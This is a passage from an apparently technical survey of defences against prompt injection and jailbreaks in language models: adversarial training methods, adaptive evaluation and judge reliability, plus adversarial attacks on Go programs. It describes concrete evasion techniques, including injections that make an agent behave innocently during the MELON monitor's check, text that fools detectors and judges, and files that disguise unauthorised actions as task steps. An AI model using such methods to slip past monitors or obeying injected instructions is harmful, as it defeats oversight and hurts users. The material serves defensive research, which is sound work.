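$$\text{SecPO:}\qquad -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}}) - G_0(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the model close to its starting point, which normally prevents training from damaging its other abilities. But here the starting point is an undefended model, and its response to an attack is what the training should remove, so staying close to it limits the improvement.

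Chen and colleagues reasoned that an ideal model would treat clean input as the undefended model does, losing no usefulness, and would respond to attacked input as though the injected text weren't there. So its response to an attacked input would be the undefended model's response to the clean version. The engineers always have the clean version, because they made the attacked input from it. SecPO therefore changes only one term of the loss, replacing the undefended model's gap on the attacked input with its gap on the clean one.

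For example, suppose that the undefended model has a gap of 100 on the clean input and −30 on the attacked one, which means that the injection has changed its preference. Partway through training, the new model's gap on the attacked input has reached 30. The loss pushes on each example with a strength of σ(−m), where m is the number inside σ in the formula:

| Loss | m | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
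| DPO | 0.1 × (30 + 30) = 6 | 0.002 |
| SecPO | 0.1 × (30 − 100) = −7 | 0.999 |

DPO has almost stopped training on this example, because the model has already improved so much from a bad starting point. SecPO continues at nearly full strength until the gap approaches 100. For any single example, the two losses push the parameters in the same direction. SecPO pushes harder on the examples where the injection most affected the undefended model, so raising DPO's learning rate would not have the same result.

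In a comparison on the same data without adversarial training, DPO reduced the log-probability of the bad responses to about −400 and SecPO to about −700. At either level, the model will practically never produce those exact responses. The figures show how strongly each loss suppresses them, but they are weak evidence about security, because an attack can succeed if the model words a bad response differently. Chen and colleagues also prove that their loss is the right one for the ideal model under certain assumptions about preferences, but they note that the proof doesn't establish that their automatically made pairs satisfy them.

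### Eight candidates, thirty rounds

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was that it trained on simple attacks from fixed templates. SecPO replaces them with attacks found by a search that runs during training. For each example in a batch, an outside language model writes 8 versions of the injection. The model being trained, in its current state, responds to all 8, and a second outside model scores from 1 to 10 how far each response follows the injected instruction. The search keeps the best version, and the first model uses the second's scores and comments to write 8 more. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, SecPO trains the model on the best injection found.

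This adds up to about 4.6 million attempts over the whole training set. The search is practical because the program processes all the examples in a batch at once. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, plus the use of the two outside models. Chen and colleagues chose this method over reinforcement learning because they thought almost no one outside the largest laboratories could afford to train a second model alongside the first.

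They tested the trained models on 1,024 examples with three attacks not used in training. An evolutionary search and a tree search had 800 attempts per example, and PISmith's trained attacker had 10. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign (DPO, simple attacks) | DPO with adversarial training | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
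| Llama 3.1 8B, evolutionary search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, evolutionary search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Stronger attacks and the new loss both improved the results in every row. In percentage points, most of the improvement came from the stronger attacks, except against the evolutionary search on Qwen, where the new loss contributed more. The table adds the changes in only one order, so it doesn't show how well the new loss would work with simple attacks.

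SecPO barely changed the models' ordinary ability. Across six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics, Llama averaged 46.9% before any defence and 47.5% after SecPO, while Qwen averaged 88.9% before and 89.1% after.

The training examples were all single requests with some attached data, but the protection carried over to agents that use tools over several steps. With 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases, the evolutionary search broke the undefended Qwen model in 81.3%, Meta-SecAlign in 78.8% and SecPO in 8.8%. On 1,838 fixed attacks against agents, the rates were 50.8%, 45.9% and 7.6%. The protection also extended to instructions written onto images, although the defensive training had used only text. With 1,600 attempts, these attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and never against SecPO.

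Successful attacks became more expensive. On AgentDojo, the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 109 to 227, and the average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The medians rose less, from 53 to 96 queries and from $2.56 to $13.20. A cost of $35 would not deter a thief who hopes to redirect a large payment. These figures understate what an attacker should expect to pay, because they exclude money spent on failed attacks, and they are imprecise, because only seven attacks on the defended model succeeded.

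Chen and colleagues examined those seven attacks and 140 successful ones from the larger set. The injected text often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a software installation. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a small program that used an outdated security function. The agent did so and completed the repair. In 75 of the 140 cases, the agent finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

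This pattern is difficult to train away. SecPO's examples contain injected instructions unrelated to the user's request, and the right response is always to ignore them. But an agent should read and use a file that really does list the steps needed for a repair. To tell such a file from an attack, the agent has to judge what the user has authorised, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian regard as the underlying problem. The method also assumes that the software correctly labels untrusted material. Chen and colleagues tested their own loss only on models with extended reasoning turned off.

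### Training both sides together

SecPO's attacker adapts to each new version of the defender, but its parameters never change. Joint training updates both models, and three recent projects applied it to jailbreaks, all with the small model Qwen2.5 7B as the defender.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, a method in which an attacker model rewrites requests and a defender model answers them, with both models updating at the same time. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, used one model for both roles, but Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily an unsafe defender.

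AdvGame also does not use the zero-sum game that Mądry and colleagues' formula describes. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender nothing useful. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with an originally harmful request or refuses an originally harmless one, so the attacker has to disguise one kind of request as the other. A judging model checks that the rewritten request still means the same thing.

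In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) keep the attacker and defender as separate models and update them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, because an ordinary model mostly refuses to write attacks. They prove that if the game between the models reaches a certain kind of equilibrium, the defender will answer every prompt safely, provided that a safe answer always exists. They add that finding this equilibrium exactly is generally impossible for large language models, so the proof describes the goal of training but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

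AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also trains the attacker first, then alternates between training the defender and the attacker every ten steps. Without that initial training, the defender wins too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

The table shows results on two sets of fixed attacks before and after training, and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

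| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 36.5% → 2.3% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGRPO | 85.9% → 21.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

All three methods work, but the table isn't a reliable way to rank them. The three teams started with the same defender, but its scores before training differ by up to 16 points, so the teams must have graded responses differently.

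Training helped less against attackers that adapt. PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, succeeded against AdvGame's defender in 7.2% of cases after training, down from 45.0%, and against MAGIC's in 25.3%, down from 44.4%. Training did little to protect MAGIC's defender against attackers who could spread a request over several turns and try ten strategies. They succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 94.9% before training.

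It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from letting the attacker learn. Wallace and colleagues found that a learning attacker produced a more robust defender. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker fixed in their method, AdvGame, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Changing either of two other design choices raised it more. The rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each response separately instead of picking the better of two, and to 49.5% when the training text came from only the newest version of each model instead of a running average of its recent versions.

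Wen and colleagues got the opposite result on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time with a frozen attacker and 19.8% with the full method. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and was worse at following instructions. The results may disagree because Wen and colleagues froze an attacker that had already learned its 20 disguises, while Paulus and colleagues froze one that had learned only to write in the right format.

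Training against a stronger attacker seems to help. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. Results from repeated runs varied by several points, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Their attacker also settled on a few ways of framing a request (mode collapse), and two standard remedies failed to fix this. They suspect this is why their defender still failed on 24.0% of an older collection of jailbreaks written in a different style. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies, as PIPETTE does.

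Joint training also takes a lot of computation. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, more than twice what SecPO used for a model of similar size.

### Matching internal states

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) studies an approach that needs much less compute. Like SecPO, it teaches the model to treat an attacked input like the clean version, but it compares the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its responses.

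Each training example consists of a clean prompt and an attacked version. The two differ in content but end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. By the time the model has read these tokens, its internal numbers reflect everything that came before. If h stands for those numbers, the loss is:

$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{shared tokens}} \big\|\, h_{\theta}(x_{\text{attacked}}) - h_{0}(x_{\text{clean}}) \,\big\|^2$$

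Training changes the model so that, just before it answers a manipulated prompt, its internal state nearly matches the state the original model would be in after reading the clean prompt. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is the undisguised harmful request, which the original model would usually refuse.

This approach suits reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Methods that train on responses must process all of that text, but this loss needs only the few shared tokens. The approach also needs few examples. Shah and colleagues used 500 stored injections, or about 100 stored jailbreaks, with similar numbers of ordinary prompts to keep the model useful.

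One comparison used identical examples to train models either on their internal states or to reproduce their own clean responses. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% of fixed injections in one benchmark succeeded after training on responses, compared with 29.6% after training on internal states. Against an attacker trained specifically on each defended model, training on internal states did better, with a 37.0% attack success rate compared with 57.4% for training on responses. It also did better against adaptive injections on three of the other four models, but on Google's Gemma-4-E4B neither method gave real protection. Training on internal states worked best against jailbreaks, where it cut the adaptive attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to almost zero on three of the five models.

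Shah and colleagues also found that much of the jailbreak defence this training produces is a shift in a single direction inside the model. Adding that shift to an undefended model makes it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from a defended one makes it comply again. Anyone who can edit the parameters could therefore probably remove the defence, so it is better suited to models that people can use only through a company's servers.

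### When stored attacks are enough

Generating attacks throughout training takes up much of the computation, so developers would prefer to reuse old ones. The Qwen results for SecPO suggest that this can work. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on injections saved from Llama's training, without running their search against Qwen during training. This took 7 hours on 8 processors. Attacks from the evolutionary search then succeeded against Qwen 13.3% of the time, close to the 12.3% for Llama, which had trained on fresh attacks.

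The search generated these stored attacks against successive versions of a model as it became harder to fool, so many of them were written to get past a partly trained defence. They also seem to depend less on one model's quirks than small pixel changes do.

The loss function also matters. With DPO, attacks still succeeded against Qwen 60.9% of the time after training on stored attacks, whereas training on fresh ones had reduced the rate for Llama to 29.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but it suggests that a good loss function can make up for outdated attacks. When Chen and colleagues used the same stored attacks with SecOPD, a rival training method, the evolutionary search's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. This large improvement took little extra effort, but the search still succeeded in about a third of cases.

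A developer with a limited budget can therefore reasonably start with stored attacks, provided they were made against a model that was already being hardened. Generating fresh attacks becomes worthwhile if a new, adaptive attack on the trained model still succeeds too often. Tests with fixed attacks can't show whether it does. In Shah and colleagues' tests, training on a few hundred stored injections reduced the success of fixed attacks on Gemma-4-E4B almost to zero, but an attacker that could practise on the model still succeeded.

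## Testing the trained model with an attacker that adapts

Suppose engineers can install one of two filters against prompt injection and know of two tricks that attackers use. Each filter always stops a different trick and always misses the other. If the engineers see the attack before they choose a filter, they can install the one that stops it, and the attack success rate is 0%. If they have to choose first and the attacker knows their choice, the rate is 100%.

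With s(d, a) for the success rate of attack a against defence d, the general rule is:

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\; s(d,a) \;\le\; \min_{d}\,\max_{a}\; s(d,a)$$

The attacker commits first on the left side, and the defender commits first on the right. A test on published attacks resembles the left side, because the engineers could study those attacks while building the defence. Releasing a model corresponds to the right side.

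*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reserves the term "adaptive attack" for one that the attacker builds after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it. The paper compares a last adaptive attack to a test set in ordinary machine learning. If the engineers change the defence in response to the result, they need a new attack on the new version.

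### A test procedure

Language models have no standard adaptive test, but recommendations from several papers fit together into one procedure:

1. Freeze the model and any filters around it, then tell the testers how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues think a credible threat model should at least give the attacker the model's design, the training method and the ability to send queries.
2. Use several kinds of attack, and count a case as broken if any of them works. Two attacks that break different halves of the cases each score 50%, but an attacker who can use both breaks everything.
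3. Allow a large budget, and record the success rate after each number of attempts. If the rate is still rising at the end, the budget was too small to find the limit.
4. Recruit people as well as programs, tell them about the defence, and reward successes.
5. Check the judge, which is the program that decides whether an attack worked, against human verdicts.
6. Measure benign utility, meaning how well the model does its ordinary work, with the defence switched on.

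*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar protocol for defences that monitor an agent's actions. The protocol also counts how often the defence asks for the user's approval. Counting refusals can miss other drawbacks for ordinary users. *Gandalf the Red*, a study based on 279,000 attacks from an online game, found that defences such as protective system prompts can make a model less useful even when they block nothing.

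### Defences that hide the signal

Research on image classifiers shows why the attacker needs to know the defence. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 32 brightness levels before classification. A tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so its calculated effect on the loss is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the levels are only about 8 steps apart on the 255-step scale, so a change of 8 still moves almost every pixel to a new level. The classifier is therefore still vulnerable to small changes, even though the gradient attack fails.

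An attacker who knows about the rounding can get the signal back by rounding the picture when calculating the classifier's answer, but ignoring the rounding when calculating which way to move each pixel. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. One cause is rounding, and another is randomness, such as resizing each picture by a random amount, which makes the gradient change from one run to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The third cause is a long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can often bypass this by rewriting the problem in other variables.

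"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random-resizing defence, had reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and described an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged gradients over the random choices reduced the accuracy to 0%.

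The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. One, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another team had reported 80% for a third defence, which combined that method with a new way of encoding pixels, but it kept only 30% under the new attack, less than adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network had not been trained against strong ones.

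One sign of this problem is that a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one. Another is that an attacker without access to the parameters does better than one with access. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to hidden gradients.

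### From images to agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) also tested eight defences against prompt injection with adaptive attacks. They used 100 test cases and two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their attacks added a string of text to the injected instruction and used gradients to tune the string against each defence.

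One defence, a separate model trained to spot injections, flagged 61% of the plain ones. The researchers then tuned the string both to hijack the agent and to look harmless to the detector, which then flagged only 1% of the attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. Tuned attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences. With no defence, plain injections had succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time.

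Part of that rise comes from using a stronger attack. To separate out the effect of adapting, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings tuned against an undefended agent. When the Llama agent had a defence that rephrases incoming text, those strings succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 54% for strings tuned to survive rephrasing. But the attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, which outsiders don't have with a commercial model.

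Nasr and colleagues tested a wider range of defences and attackers in 2025, in work later published at the USENIX Security conference. All their attacks repeat four steps: propose some attack texts, score them, select the best and update the method. They did this in four ways:

- Gradients tuned the attack text token by token. They used this on only one defence.
- A language model learned by reinforcement, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
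- An evolutionary search used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each case.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers picked whichever attacks seemed most promising for each of 12 defences. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
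|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text, itself tuned against attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on good and bad responses to injections | 96% |
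| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading the text | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The contrast with static tests is clearest for Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of cases on the same benchmark, and half of its successes took 37 queries or fewer. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier work that trained image classifiers on fixed or weak attacks. A similar search later succeeded in only 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases against SecPO, which trains on fresh attacks.

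Attackers do better against the MELON defence when they know how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time on a dummy task, summarising some text, and flags an attack if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Once the attacker knew this, the search found injections that told the agent to behave innocently whenever it was summarising.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks and underlying models. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without an added defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this. PIGuard had a better result, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

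On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Only three people tried every scenario. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the contest is good evidence that a test should include many people, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person beats a program.

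### What an attacker learns from refusals

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. It sets language models against each other in 21 scenarios, such as persuading a model that reviews expenses to approve a false claim. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as if an outsider kept opening new conversations.

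| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken by round 5 | Broken by round 10 | Broken by round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

A single-round test would have rated all three models as almost perfectly safe. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final rates, 8.3% to 19.0%. In either version, the rise could come from more attempts or from learning between them. A separate test on three scenarios kept the limit at 15 attempts and varied only the attacker's memory. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still large if only the other 11 are counted.

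The failure rate also depended on the attacker. Opus won 16.8% of its battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, so a tester using only GPT-5.4 would have found about a third as many failures as one using only Opus.

Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the overall rates did not show. In further tests with Opus attacking each defender 60 times, the attacker obtained a previous user's password from Opus 38 times and from Gemini 12 times. Forged review scores for a research paper never fooled Opus but fooled Gemini 47 times. A developer choosing between these models would need the results for its own kind of task.

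### When the judge is wrong

Researchers rarely read thousands of responses themselves. They use a judge, usually a language model or a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Together they determine the reported rate:

$$\text{reported ASR} = \text{true ASR} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

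*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If the true success rate were 30%, the measured rate would be 35% with the classifier and 2% with a judge that had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.06.

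The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to fixed rules. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

False alarms add up when a test counts an attack as successful after a single flagged response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that generates many responses looked strongest, but it had the lowest success rate of the attacks compared after a correction for the judge's precision. The proposed remedy is to count an attack on a request as successful only after several responses have been flagged.

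Attacks can also fool the models that judge responses. In the study of 596 responses, adding innocent framing around unchanged harmful text reversed the language-model judges' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. Adding a single sentence of refusal at the start reversed them 39% to 88% of the time. A defence could therefore get credit for a response that begins with a refusal and then complies.

An attacker trained against an automatic score may learn to exploit the score instead of the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the attacker could choose which phrase the model had to produce. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This scored well but did not test the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*,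 point out that an automatic score can also overstate a defence's strength. A defence that uses the scoring judge as its own filter will get a perfect score, even if the judge misses most harmful text.

Attacks on agents are easier to judge because a program can check whether the agent called the wrong tool, but simple checks can miss failures. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successful attacks using their main rules, which mostly checked specific parts of each response. Searching the whole response for forbidden text raised the count to 152. Some of the additional cases were refusals that quoted the secret, and others only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

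### When every attack fails

One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but if every attack fails, the test shows only that those attackers didn't succeed with that budget. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

An experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates the difference. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker on 100 scenarios. In each, an injection had to make an agent take an action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The attacker was 16 copies of a language model that worked in pairs, shared notes and could try up to 320 injections in total.

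When three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of their first 150 attempts in every scenario. A tester who stopped there would have reported an attack success rate of zero, but that result depended on the attackers' weakness. When Gemini 4 Argon itself played the attacker, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 with the full budget.

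An attacker can also carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Against a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker failed in 35% of scenarios when it started each one from scratch, but in 5% when it could save and reuse successful strategies. Many tests treat every scenario separately, so they don't measure this kind of learning.

The agents in these tests had no filters or other protection outside the model. The injected actions were mostly harmless, and a model might be less likely to follow a request to transfer money. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to find out whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source or only avoids actions that look dangerous.

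### How large a budget is realistic

A stranger who emails somebody else's AI assistant seldom sees what the assistant did, and can't send 800 versions of the message without attracting attention. The success rate after hundreds of attempts therefore greatly overstates the chance that any one malicious email will work. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that several layers of protection that each stop most attacks might be good enough in practice.

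Athalye and colleagues reply that a limit on the attacker's computing power is not meaningful, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is convincing when attackers have the model's parameters and can work on their own computers, but less so when they have to send each attempt to a company that can watch for suspicious activity and close their accounts.

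Most of the 12 defences would have failed even if the attacker had been allowed far fewer queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, half of the successful searches against Spotlighting needed 14 queries or fewer, and most searches made little progress after 100 to 200. The query limit matters more for Gemini 4 Argon, because most of the successful attacks came after the first 150 attempts.

How realistic a large attack budget is depends largely on whether the attacker can practise first. Anyone can open an account with a popular assistant, try attacks on it in private, and send the victim only what worked. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 sequences of messages that had already succeeded once. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. A large budget is therefore fairly realistic for a widely sold assistant whose setup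 the attacker can copy, and less so for a private system with unknown tools and instructions.

Developers can report attack success rates from both kinds of test. The rate for an attacker with full knowledge and many attempts better shows whether training has removed a weakness, while the rate for an attacker with an outsider's access and only a few attempts is closer to the risk that a customer faces. If a developer can run only one test, the first is more useful, because a defence that withstands it should also withstand the same attackers when they have fewer attempts and less information.

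## A full trial of the procedure in the game of Go

Researchers have gone through the whole procedure several times with KataGo, which was the strongest public Go program when this work began in 2022. They trained an attacker, KataGo's developer trained the program on the attacks, and the researchers then trained new attackers against the updated program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

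*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why Go should be easier to defend than most settings. The best programs play far better than any person. An attacker can only make legal moves, so it has far fewer options than somebody who can write any text in an email. Training already includes an opponent. In principle, engineers also don't have to trade ordinary skill for robustness, because a perfect player would have both. If adversarial training fails in Go, greater skill alone is unlikely to make it work in other settings.

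### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it also searches possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. Without search, the 2022 version played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, but with 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best human.

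Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's parameters. The attacker's network started from random values, partly so that it would find weaknesses instead of becoming another good Go player. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, because a beginner loses every game to the full-strength program and learns little. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

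The first successful attack exploited the scoring at the end of the game. Under the rules for computer Go, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even stones that could not escape capture. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as though it had already won. The attacker then passed too, ending the game with the higher score. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

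Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a much more serious weakness, which also worked without the patch:

| KataGo's search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
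| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer and still loses most games to the adversary.

Training the new attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this at about 14% of the computing used for KataGo. The full version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) raises KataGo's total to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to 10%.

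### The cyclic attack

The attacker starts by building a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which is usually easy, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

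An amateur would see the danger, and most amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo beats professionals but loses to the attacker, so humans, KataGo and the attacker form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker therefore hasn't found an easier way to play Go well.

To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The numbers were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few groups of them differed sharply in the 26th. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same groups in a similar way. This links these groups to the error but doesn't explain how the network makes it.

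Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. People can adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

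### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start some practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and training the program against it. The third was to replace the program's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

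In the table, the old attacker is the original cyclic attacker, except in the second row, where it is the new attacker from the first row. Computing is measured in GPU-days, and the attackers' totals include the training of the earlier attackers they were built from.

| Defended program | Old attacker wins | New attacker wins | Computing for the program | Computing for the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
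| KataGo of December 2023, trained on constructed positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 33,482 | 4,476 (1,098 of it new) |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 41,511 | 3,671 (293 of it new) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 28,296 | 7,337 (1,005 of it new) |
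| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 563 | 2,632 (409 of it new) |

#### Constructed positions

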